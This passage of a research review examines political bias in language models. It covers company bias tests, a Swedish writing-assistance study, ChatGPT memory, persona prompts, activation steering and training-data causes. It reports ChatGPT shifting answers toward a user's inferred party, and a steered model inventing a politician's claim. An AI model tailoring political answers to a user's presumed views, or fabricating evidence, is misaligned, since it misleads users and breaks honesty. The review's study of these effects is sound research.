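The replication also had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, score the remaining answers for which side each answer favoured. They scored 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers as leaning at least somewhat to the left, and 21.1% as lacking substantive consideration of right-leaning arguments. Of Claude's answers, 29.5% leaned left, and all of those took the right-leaning view seriously. A third scoring, meant to allow for loaded questions, put 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers left of centre, but only 10.5% were solidly left. It put 15.8% of Claude's answers on the centre-left and found no partisan preference in 81.1%.

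Of the same 95 answers, 15.8% are slanted if a judge looks for missing arguments and 72.6% if the judge looks for a preference. The Post's test greatly overstated how often GPT-5.5 leaves out the other side in normal use, but it correctly showed which side the model favours.

The preference scores are also less certain than the labels. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 178 of the Post's 180 labels, but those record only whether an argument is present. Deciding which of two arguments an answer treats more favourably is a finer judgement. The main checks on it were the models' scoring of each other and a manual review of a random subset. Each tested model also had the same maker as one of the judges.

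### The companies' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic have each built an automatic test of slant that uses a language model as the judge. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) starts with 100 topics and five questions on each, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the charged liberal question asks why the country funds "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one describes an invasion and asks why the military isn't at the border. The neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests.

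The chatbot answers all of these roughly 500 questions, and another model, GPT-5 in its "thinking" mode, checks each answer for five faults:

- User invalidation means dismissing the user's view, for example by putting their words in scare quotes.
- User escalation means repeating and amplifying the slant of the question.
- Personal political expression means presenting a political opinion as the model's own.
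- Asymmetric coverage means stressing one side when the user hasn't asked for that.
- Political refusal means declining to discuss a political question without a valid reason.

The grader then gives the answer a score from 0 to 1, where higher means more biased. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the example answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. The overall score measures the amount of bias but not whether it leans left or right.

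OpenAI also applied the test to a sample of real conversations and estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure depends heavily on the denominator, which includes non-political responses such as recipes and code. If only 1% of responses were answers to political questions, up to 1% of those answers could show signs of bias.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests whether a model treats opposing political sides equally. The model is given two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as one for an essay in favour of the Democrats' health policy and one for an essay in favour of the Republicans'. The test used 1,350 such pairs, covering nine kinds of task on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the pairs on three criteria: even-handedness, meaning that both answers are similarly helpful, detailed and well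 supported; whether the answers acknowledge opposing views; and whether the model refused either request. A pair scores low on even-handedness if, for example, one side gets three detailed paragraphs and the other gets a few bullet points.

Even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, but in only 46% of its answers. The models rarely refused; Llama 4 did so most often, at 9%. In a 2026 system card (a report of a new model's test results), Anthropic describes its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models as similar to earlier ones on prompts about bias and integrity.

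These scores don't contradict the Post's, because a model can write equally good essays for both parties on request and still give the left-leaning answer when a user asks what should happen. The test conditions also differed. Anthropic tested Claude with its app's system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed, and tested GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. The Post used programming interfaces and its own short prompt, so Claude answered without the instructions to be even-handed.

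Both companies have an interest in good scores, especially because of the July 2025 executive order on government purchases. Fortune (2025) presents Anthropic's test as a response to the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". Hall considers both tests serious and thoughtful, but he objects that a biased model may not recognise its own bias and that the public is unlikely to trust a company's grades for its own product. He also reports that models' ratings of slant often differ from those of American readers.

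Some evidence counts against crude favouritism. Two competitors ranked above Claude in Anthropic's own test, and the company published the prompts and code so that others could repeat it. When GPT-5 graded a sample of the same answers, it agreed with Claude on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement among human graders in a similar exercise. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models were uneven at detecting extreme political bias in texts, but that a model's own position on political questionnaires did not significantly predict its errors.

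Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because models with similar training may miss the same problems. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* also shows that the two graders, GPT-5 and Claude, applied the instructions differently. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer only said that the issue was complex and didn't do what the user had asked, while Claude marked such pairs down.

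The more serious conflict of interest is that each company defines fairness, trains its models to meet that definition and then grades them by it. During training, Anthropic rewards Claude for traits such as answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. A high score shows that the training worked by the company's standard, but readers with a different idea of fairness could still see a slant.

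### Writing tasks from a Swedish election

Nearly all of this evidence is American. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, tested six models in Swedish shortly before the parliamentary election of September 2026. They took 97 policy proposals from three popular websites that match voters with parties, and added ten of their own. They then combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, letters and social media posts, in a neutral, a positive and a negative version:

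$$107 \times 77 \times 3 = 24{,}717 \text{ prompts per model}$$

Of the 148,302 texts, 146,350 were usable. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted them into five levels, from entirely in favour of the proposal to entirely against it, with a separate category for refusals. The researchers have prepared 540 texts for two human coders to check, but that check is not yet complete.

With neutral prompts, OpenAI's model wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok wrote mostly one-sided texts in favour on 50 proposals, and DeepSeek on 38. No model argued mostly against any proposal. The neutral prompts often suggested a side, so this doesn't show that the models favoured every proposal. The paper's example of a neutral prompt is a request for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro.

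Answers to two proposals about gender show how wording affects the models and how Grok differs from the rest. One proposal, a progressive one, would introduce a third legal gender. The other, a conservative one, would repeal Sweden's Gender Recognition Act. On a scale from -2 (against) to +2 (in favour), the five other models averaged +0.83 on the first and +0.79 on the second, so they tended to support whatever the prompt proposed. Grok took the conservative side on both, scoring -0.46 and +1.92. It was also more favourable than the others to requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, and to punishing young offenders more harshly.

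The comparison with political parties is less informative. The researchers measured the average distance between each model's scores and each party's positions, and the Social Democrats were closest to all six models, at 1.45 to 1.52 points. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) summarises this as near the middle of Swedish politics. But the parties' positions are all coded as -2, -1, +1 or +2, so a model that always wrote perfectly balanced text, scoring 0, would be one or two points from every party on every proposal. Its average distance from a party would depend only on how strong that party's positions were, and the party with the mildest positions would be closest. If half of a party's positions were strong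 and half mild, the distance would be 1.5, about the same as the distances measured for the Social Democrats.

The study's main contribution is therefore its results on individual issues. A model can be balanced on most subjects and one-sided on a few, which an average over all subjects would hide. The balanced texts from OpenAI's model are also consistent with the replication of the Post's test, in which GPT-5.5 presented both sides far more often when it could write longer answers.

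### The same question from different accounts

The Post and the Swedish researchers questioned the models through programming interfaces, which gave the models no information about the person asking. ChatGPT has a memory feature that lets it use what a user has told it in earlier conversations. A project at Princeton studied the effect of this memory in the four days before the American midterms of November 2026. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) gives preliminary results.

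The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. Each user installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 rated every answer from -3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) and were not shown which answers had used memory.

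ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so an answer with memory and one without may differ by chance rather than because of personalisation. The researchers therefore took the average gap between answers with and without memory and subtracted the average gap between two answers under the same setting. For example, if answers to a repeated question differed by 0.6 points across the two settings and by 0.5 points within the same setting, the effect of memory would be 0.1 points. The study found an effect of about that size, at 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point.

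ChatGPT's memory moved its answers toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The shift seems to come from what the answers emphasised, since their sources and tone hardly changed. The judges found an outright recommendation on how to vote in only two of 576 answers to questions about voting, both with memory on.

This effect is much smaller than the shifts that *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* found when the questioner claimed to be a conservative Republican. Those prompts stated a party outright and used multiple-choice questions, while a user's chat history may contain only hints about their politics. The Princeton figure may also be slightly too low, because even with memory off, a model often has access to the user's name and approximate location.

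Individual answers can differ widely even when the average is small. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer was rated -3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. A single pair like this could be chance, but an audit through an API would have recorded only the neutral kind of answer.

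## Moving a model by instructions and by its internal states

A new instruction can change a chatbot's default, which is how it answers when nobody has given it a political role. A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a person with a stated outlook, and anyone who can write a prompt can use one. Activation steering changes the model's internal numbers while it writes, which requires access to the model itself. Both test steerability, which is how far and in which directions a model's answers move under a given intervention.

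### Distance covered and distance left

Two measures of steerability can give opposite results. Displacement is the distance between a model's default position and the position it moves to. Proximity is the distance remaining between the new position and the target, so a lower figure means a closer match. Suppose a model's default economic coordinate is -4, left of center. A tester tells it to answer as a committed socialist, then as a committed free-marketeer, with the two ends of the axis as the targets. Because the model starts nearer the socialist end, it can move less under the socialist instruction and still finish closer to its target.

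| Persona | Default | New position | Displacement | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist | -4 | -8 | 4 | 2 |
| Free-marketeer | -4 | +5 | 9 | 5 |

The model started 6 points from the left end of the scale and 14 from the right. Each instruction moved it about two-thirds of the way to the corresponding end, so it followed the two about equally well. It looks more than twice as steerable to the right if we measure how far it moved, but more steerable to the left if we measure how close it came to each end.

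The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model in *Navigating the digital spectrum* behaved similarly. Its average economic coordinate was -2.73 by default, +6.94 with a laissez-faire persona and -7.42 with a Marxist one. The laissez-faire persona moved the model about twice as far as the Marxist one did, but to a slightly less extreme position.

### Twelve personas, seven commercial models

In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) applied both measures to seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. They wrote personas for four directions (economic left, economic right, libertarian and authoritarian), each at three strengths, and put them in the system prompt. The personas were 70 to 250 words long and used phrases such as "You believe". The models then answered a 70-item questionnaire of the 8Values type,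 which scores each axis from 0 to 100 and offers a neutral option. Each model took it ten times with each persona and ten times without one, for a total of 63,700 answers.

The persona accounted for 88% of the variance on the economic axis and 93% on the axis from progress to tradition. The model accounted for 2.5% and 0.7%. The interaction between persona and model accounted for another 8% and 5%, meaning that models differed in how they responded to the same persona.

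These shares depend heavily on how extreme the personas are. If two models always score 10 points apart, whatever persona they adopt, the variance from the model is 5², or 25. When the personas move both models 40 points to either side, the variance from the persona is 40², or 1,600, and model identity accounts for about 1.5% of the total. When the personas move them only 5 points to either side, model identity accounts for half, even though the models are still 10 points apart.

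Bućan and colleagues chose personas that would span the map, and they accept that this partly explains the large persona share. They argue that it does not explain the small model share, because a model that resisted the personas would have raised it. This is only partly right, because the personas pulled in opposite directions. A model that ignored all of them could still have had an average close to the others', and its resistance would have appeared mainly in the interaction. Each model's average displacement is better evidence that none of them resisted. It ranged from 24 points for DeepSeek's model to 33 for Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Prompt length does not explain these shifts, since a 228-word persona with no political content moved DeepSeek's model by only 4 points.

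Sakhawat and colleagues found the reverse, with model identity accounting for over 90% of the variance, because they changed the wording of the instructions but kept the persona fixed. This left differences between models as the main source of variation. Their figure is useful for comparing two chatbots' defaults, while the newer figure is useful to a company deciding what it could make a chatbot say through the system prompt.

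The strongest economic personas showed the same pattern as the invented example. The right-wing persona moved the models 52 points on average and the left-wing persona moved them 38, but the models finished closer to the left-wing target (7.9 points away) than to the right-wing one (11.5 points away). Six of the seven models had started left of centre, so they had further to go to reach the right-wing target. A study that measured only displacement could therefore mistakenly report that models are easier to push to the right.

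Bućan and colleagues extend this explanation to authority, where it works less well. On the questionnaire's axis for state power against liberty, the models' average default was about 56, close to the middle. The hardline authoritarian persona lowered the average to about 6, covering 89% of the available distance. The radical libertarian persona raised it by 29 points to about 85, covering 67%. The models' starting point cannot explain why they followed the authoritarian persona more completely. The wording might, because each persona had only one version and the authoritarian text may have been more forceful.

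Some of the movement came from models giving fewer neutral answers. With no persona, they chose the neutral option 38% of the time on average, ranging from 6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 82% for Qwen3.6 Max. With the strongest left-wing persona, the average fell to 2%. A model such as Qwen3.6 Max can therefore have a default near the centre and still move a long way when it is instructed to take a side.

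More extreme instructions did not always move a model further. Five of the seven models scored less left-wing on economics with the most extreme left-wing persona than with the intermediate one. Bućan and colleagues suggest that safety training may restrain the models at the extremes, but the questionnaire could also be responsible. The extreme persona treats all private wealth as theft. A person who believed that might reject a mild proposal to tax or regulate companies because it leaves them in private hands, and the scoring would count that rejection as right-wing.

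### Combinations that models find hard

The first 12 personas each took a position on one axis. In two smaller experiments, the same researchers wrote personas that combined two positions, such as economically left-wing and socially traditional. All seven models came 6 to 13 points closer to the familiar pairings (left with progressive, right with traditional) than to the crossed ones. Personas that mentioned only economics and state power also shifted the models on tradition. For example, the authoritarian right-wing persona put every model on the traditional side.

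The models may have learned that certain views usually go together, but the questionnaire could also produce this pattern, because a single 8Values statement can count toward several axes. Bućan and colleagues could not separate the two causes. *Navigating the digital spectrum* provides a useful second test because it used the PCT, which has no such overlap. It gave each of its eight models five personas, one for each quadrant of the map and one centrist. The table shows the share of answers that point toward the persona's side (0.50 by chance) for the largest model in each family.

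| Persona | Gemma 3 27B, economic | Gemma 3 27B, social | Qwen 3 32B, economic | Qwen 3 32B, social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian left | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Libertarian right | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Authoritarian left | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Authoritarian right | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

The crossed combinations, libertarian-right and authoritarian-left, again worked least well. The share of libertarian answers was almost the same with the libertarian-right persona as without a persona (0.70 and 0.69). With the authoritarian-left persona, both models gave clearly left-wing economic answers, but only about half of their social answers were authoritarian. The seven models above one billion parameters averaged 0.74 on economics and 0.48 on social questions. The paper concludes that this persona usually fails to make social answers more authoritarian.

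That conclusion is based on comparing the answers with chance. The persona did move the models from their own defaults. Every answer falls on one side or the other, so the published default figures also give the share of authoritarian answers, which averaged about 37% for the same seven models. The persona raised that share by 11 points, to 48%, and the share of left-wing economic answers by 12 points, from 62% to 74%. The two shifts were nearly equal, but the social answers ended up further from their target because they began on the opposite side.

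Refusals do not explain the shortfall. When the models explained their answers in a chat version of the test, a search for refusal phrases matched only 0.04% of the authoritarian-left explanations on social questions. The explanations suggest that the questionnaire may be a cause. Gemma 3 27B rejected a statement of racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality, and rejected "an eye for an eye" in favour of rehabilitation. Both answers count as libertarian, yet someone who favours a one-party socialist state could give them sincerely. The social axis combines traditional morality with state power, and the authoritarian-left persona only implies support for state power.

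Larger models followed the personas more clearly, and the two largest Gemma models took well-separated positions across most of the map. Long descriptions of a persona's principles pushed the larger models further out than a short label did, but made no difference to models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. Each family included only four sizes, so these patterns may not hold for other models.

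With the centrist persona, the models mostly kept the same positions but expressed them less strongly. Gemma 3 27B chose a "strongly" option on 61% of economic propositions by default and on 21% as a centrist. The left-leaning share of its economic answers fell only from 71% to 64%, and the libertarian share of its social answers stayed at about 70%. On the map, this looks like a move toward the middle because mild answers count for less than strong ones.

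A persona that moves a model several points on the map may have much less effect on other tasks. The same researchers had the models judge whether texts were hate speech. Changing the persona or its wording shifted the estimated probability of hate speech by at most about 0.13. On a test of whether 30 debate topics expressed a positive or negative attitude, political personas lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points, whichever side they took, and the centrist persona lowered it by about 3.

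### Finding a political direction inside a model

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, every token has its own long list of numbers, called activations. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token in each. Persona prompts already change these numbers. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) compared models' internal representations of common English words under liberal and conservative personas, and found that consistent differences appear after about half the layers. Activation steering makes such changes directly, in three steps:

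1. Researchers run the model on texts from the left and the right and record its activations.
2. They look for a direction that separates the two groups. The simplest method is to average the activations for each side and subtract one average from the other. Another is to train a probe, a small statistical model that predicts a text's political side from the activations, and to use the probe's weights.
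3. While the model writes, software adds a multiple of that direction to the activations at every token.

If $h$ is the original list of numbers and $v$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, the altered list is

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\sigma\,v$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how much activations normally vary along the direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. Changing the sign of $\alpha$ reverses the push. Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the averages were (1, 2) for liberal texts and (4, 6) for conservative ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by the length gives $v$ = (0.6, 0.8). If the model's current state is (2, 5) and $\sigma$ is 1, then $\alpha = 5$ changes it to (5, 9), and $\alpha = -5$ changes it to (-1, 1). The remaining layers calculate the next token from the altered numbers.

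Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, used American politicians to find a political direction in models' internal states. They asked three models with 7 billion parameters for a statement by each of 552 politicians, made up of the president and the members of the 2019–2021 Congress. They then trained probes to predict each politician's position on a liberal-conservative scale derived from votes in Congress. Each probe read a single attention head, one of 1,024 components in each model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For politicians left out of training, predictions from the best heads had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with actual positions, compared with about 0.15 for probes trained on shuffled scores.

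To check whether the models had simply memorised the politicians' public scores, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without further training, to 400 news outlets. The predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with human analysts' ratings of the outlets' slant, so the direction reflects something more general than voting records. It may still largely reflect what the models have learned about famous names.

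They then had the models write 1,134 short essays on nine issues while steering them at different strengths. GPT-4o rated the essays from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and its ratings closely matched those of ten people, some from each party and some from neither. The correlation between steering strength and the essay's slant was 0.61 for Llama 2, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. Squaring these figures suggests that steering explains roughly 37% of the variation in slant for Llama 2 and 15% for the other two. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion and less well on free speech and trust in science. Changing the early and middle layers had an effect, but changing the last layers had almost none. At strengths beyond 30 in either direction, the text became incoherent.

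### Steering across languages and issues

Gurgurov and colleagues tested whether steering also moves a model on the PCT. As the steering direction, they used the difference between Llama 3.1 8B's average activations on 1,280 liberal texts and on 1,280 conservative texts. Steering a quarter of the attention heads toward either side moved the model's coordinates toward that side with all 11 wordings of the prompt. The direction came from English texts, but it also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

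The results in other languages are less reliable because steering produced many unusable answers. At the strength used for the main result, liberal steering in Turkish left 33 of the 62 propositions without a usable answer, compared with fewer than one before steering. Conservative steering in Romanian left 26, compared with three. If the scoring program skipped these answers, it treated them as "agree", which pulls the coordinate toward the authoritarian side. The Romanian shift would then look larger than it was, and the Turkish shift smaller. In English and Slovenian, the model still answered almost every proposition.

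A questionnaire also cannot show how steering affects ordinary prose. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a partisan direction in the same Llama model. A randomly chosen Republican tweet lies further along this direction than a randomly chosen Democratic one about 94% of the time. Tam had the model complete 150 unfinished sentences and questions. It wrote that Medicare for All would be "more equitable and effective" when steered left, and called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right. In the rightward completion, it also attributed a specific claim about tax increases to the Republican congressman Mo Brooks, for which Tam could find no source. Steering thus changed the slant of the text and also produced false evidence for it.

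Tam describes the reversals as reliable, but the published examples are mixed. The paper prints pairs of completions for five political prompts, and two of the pairs clearly switch sides. Both versions oppose repealing Obamacare, and the version steered to the left calls enlarging the Supreme Court a "grave threat". Tam also presents steering as evidence that chatbots adapt to the politics they infer in a user. The experiments changed the activations directly and never varied the user, so they show that the model can write for either side, but not that it adapts to a user's politics.

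One left-right direction also cannot control economic and social views separately. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) uses pairs of opposing statements to learn a separate direction for each of several political dimensions.

Some researchers use steering to reduce a model's political lean. *Steering Towards Fairness* (Nadeem, Dras and Naseem, 2025) combines directions from five layers of two small models and reports a 50% reduction in social bias, but less than 5% in economic bias. Its measure of bias is too crude to support either figure. It counts words from short lists, such as "rights" and "diversity" for progressives and "traditional" and "heritage" for conservatives, and divides the difference between the two counts by their sum. A reply whose only listed word is a single "rights" gets the maximum progressive score, and adding "traditional"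 once, even to criticize traditional views, brings the score to zero.

A follow-up, *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026), aligns the directions found in different languages and steers more strongly when the model is more certain of its next word. This is meant to correct confident bias without disturbing balanced answers. But the method would steer just as strongly when the model is certain because the facts are clear.

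### Which outlook is the model's own

All these steering experiments used open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, since outsiders cannot normally access the internal states of commercial chatbots. They show that one such model can represent several political outlooks and write from any of them. Keeping track of a politician's party helps a model predict the next word of their speech, so a model pretrained on enough political text would probably develop an internal direction for political outlook whether or not it had a political lean.

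A political direction is poor evidence of a political opinion. Researchers choose the labels, and the calculation finds whatever best separates the texts they supplied, so the direction does not indicate which side the model favours. Kim and colleagues did find that all three of their models wrote somewhat liberal essays without steering, but that finding concerns the models' default behaviour, and questionnaires had already shown it.

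Removing the direction comes closer to testing what the model would write without partisanship. Tam did this by subtracting the partisan component from the model's activations at one layer. The completion about Bernie Sanders became a plain biographical sentence, and the one about the minimum wage listed benefits and costs. But the completion about Medicare for All now described it as "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy", a conservative view, while the one about Obamacare still opposed repeal. Tam suggests that the model may have a left-wing lean that extends beyond this direction, and counts the completion about the Supreme Court as an example. However, that completion describes enlarging the court as a disaster, the usual Republican position, so the printed examples do not consistently favor either side.

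Tam's other explanations are more plausible. Partisanship may occupy several directions, or later layers may rebuild what the subtraction removed. In either case, the edited model is still partly partisan, so its output cannot serve as a neutral baseline. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) takes a more promising approach. It measures the same direction in a base model and in the assistant built from it, which can show what post-training changed.

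## What pretraining data and human feedback contribute

Comparing base models with the assistants built on them can help show where the default lean comes from. Researchers and commentators have proposed at least six causes. Several could operate at once, but they would have different effects.

### What could cause the lean

The pretraining text may be mostly left-leaning. A model trained to continue such text will tend to produce more of it, so base models should already lean left, especially on issues where the text does. The lean could instead come from the people who write example answers and rate the model's answers. In that case, base models should be close to neutral, and the lean should appear during post-training and vary with who took part.

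Training for accuracy would make a model lean left if the facts on contested subjects more often support the left's claims. The lean should then be largest on subjects with factual answers, such as climate change. Training against harm and bigotry could also make a model lean left if racist and violent text often appears online beside ordinary conservative opinion, because a model that learns to avoid such text could learn to avoid conservative opinion too. The lean should then be largest on immigration and gay rights.

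A model with an international outlook might look left-wing only by American standards, since conservatives in many countries accept public health care. The Dutch voting results fit this explanation, because the models came out near the Christian Democrats, but the Swiss results don't, because all 66 models were left of the parliament's average on the candidates' questionnaire. Companies' written policies could explain differences between companies and sudden changes, such as Grok's in July 2025. But OpenAI and Anthropic ask their models for balance, so their policies don't directly explain why those models lean left.

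### Politics in the training text

Few companies publish their training text, but the makers of OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia did. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled between 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each dataset, excluding code and mathematics, and had two language models classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

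| Dataset | Use | Left | Right | Left documents per right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | OLMo, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO mix | OLMo, preferred and rejected answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

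The example answers are the most one-sided, although they take up only 3 gigabytes, against about 4,000 for Dolma 3.

The ratios depend on a classifier that, in a check on news articles, labeled 14% of the neutral ones as left- or right-leaning. About 95% of the pretraining documents are neutral, so even a much lower error rate could account for many of the documents it called political. But it missed left-leaning articles more often than right-leaning ones, which would make the imbalance look smaller than it is. A separate count, based on the known leanings of news outlets, also found more left-leaning than right-leaning articles in three of the four pretraining datasets.

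*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) also counted news content by outlet, but found more from the hyperpartisan right than from the hyperpartisan left. In FineWeb, a large English web dataset, the hyperpartisan right's share rose from 19.3% in the 2020 release to 24.8% in the 2025 release, and the hyperpartisan left's from 18.9% to 22.4%. This need not contradict Ceron and colleagues, because a count of hyperpartisan outlets omits the mainstream left-leaning press. Both shares may have risen because politically neutral outlets are the most likely to block AI companies' web crawlers. Among neutral outlets, 58% block OpenAI's crawler, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. If the mix of training text causes models' political lean, this trend should push newer models slightly to the right, unless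 companies correct for it.

Ceron and colleagues also tested whether models take the same positions as their training text. They gave the models each of 239 statements from European voting-advice websites 2,160 times, in varied wording, and grouped the answers into eight policy issues. They calculated the training documents' stance on an issue as the number of documents supporting it minus the number opposing it, divided by their sum. If 300 documents support a larger welfare state and 100 oppose it, the stance is 0.5. The average correlation between a model's stances and those of its training documents was 0.88. For OLMo, the correlation was 0.92 before post-training and rose to 0.96 after training on example answers.

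These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the pretraining datasets also correlate with one another, at 0.96 on average. If a model correlates at 0.88 with its own pretraining data, it must correlate at 0.71 or more with any dataset that correlates at 0.96 with that data, even one it was not trained on. With only eight issues, almost any two sources that support left-wing policies and oppose right-wing ones will match closely. A more specific match is that stances on law and order were weak in most of the datasets and most of the models.

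Researchers can test whether training text affects a model's political orientation by changing the text. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues continued the pretraining of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites and Reddit. The models generally moved toward the political leaning of the added text. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social coordinate on the PCT from 2.97 to -3.03. Most shifts were much smaller, and more text and more rounds of training didn't push RoBERTa to the extremes.

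This result is old and comes from models that predate chatbots, but it shows that pretraining text can shift a model's political orientation. It doesn't show that ordinary web text produces a left-libertarian model, because the 14 models Feng and colleagues tested without extra training were spread over all four quadrants of the map.

### Why base models are hard to score

If pretraining produces the lean, base models should have it. Rozado gave political tests to base versions of GPT and Llama 2, and their average scores were close to neutral. But random answers score about the same, and the models' replies were often incoherent. Rozado calls the result "suggestive but ultimately inconclusive". *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports that Llama and OLMo base models didn't reply "yes" or "no" at all when asked directly. When the researchers supplied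 answered survey questions as examples, the OLMo base model said "no" disproportionately often, whatever the question.

Poor comprehension can make a model's political lean look smaller than it is. Suppose a model would score -4 on the economic axis if it based all its answers on the propositions, but it does so for only a quarter of them and answers the rest at random. Its expected score is about -1. Post-training that taught it to follow instructions, with no political content, would move the score to -4. A measured lean that grows during post-training may therefore have been present before post-training began.

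Other evidence points to a small lean in base models. Rozado counted phrases in their writing and found that it leaned slightly Democratic. Ceron and colleagues found that the OLMo base model took mostly the same positions as the finished assistant, but more weakly.

The clearest case of a preference that appears only after post-training is for a country rather than for the left or right. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, gave seven base models and their chat versions short accounts of disputes between two countries and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They also asked which had acted less justifiably, and kept only the 31 of 79 scenarios where the second answer was usually the opposite of the first, as it should be. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was neutral toward China as a base model but favoured it by odds of about 18 to 1 after post-training.

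Six of the seven models shifted in the direction associated with their maker's country, but that could easily be chance, and only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China. Bladon and Bent accept that the base models may have had preferences that the questions did not reveal. They blame "the humans" in their title, although they compared models before and after post-training and did not study who wrote or rated the answers.

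### The people who write and rate answers

The theory that raters pass on their politics owes much to Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, who compared nine models with 60 groups of Americans on 1,498 Pew survey questions. They scored the match between a model $m$ and a group $G$ as

$$A = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W(D_m(q), D_G(q))}{N_q - 1}\right)$$

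Here $D_m(q)$ and $D_G(q)$ are the shares of the model's and the group's answers that fall on each option, and $N_q$ is the number of options. The distance $W$ is the smallest average number of steps that answers must move along the scale to turn one set of shares into the other. Suppose there are four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all". Half of the group picks the first and half picks the second, while the model always picks the first. Half of the answers must move one step, so $W$ is 0.5 and the match is 1 - 0.5/3, or 0.83.

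OpenAI's base model davinci matched liberals and conservatives about equally well, scoring 0.774 and 0.773. A later model trained with human feedback, text-davinci-003, scored 0.721 for liberals and 0.683 for conservatives. OpenAI's feedback-trained models also matched educated and wealthy people best. These groups are similar to the raters OpenAI described for an earlier model, who were mostly young people with college degrees, but Santurkar and colleagues caution that nobody outside the company knows who rated the production models. Feedback doesn't always have this effect, since a feedback-trained model from AI21 Labs still resembled a base model.

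The same study found that base models best matched moderates and people on low incomes. That result may be weak evidence of the base models' opinions. OpenAI's small base model ada matched every ideological group better than any other model did, although it was among the least capable. A model that answers almost at random spreads its answers over all the options, so it will best match the groups whose members disagree most with one another.

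*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) applied the same kind of measure to seven reward models, which grade a chatbot's answers during post-training. They best matched people from the American South with less formal education, which is not the group that the liberal-rater theory would suggest. But two of the seven, UltraRM and a model from the OpenAssistant project, gave higher scores to left-leaning statements in an earlier study, *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024). A reward model's apparent politics therefore depends on the test, as a chatbot's does.

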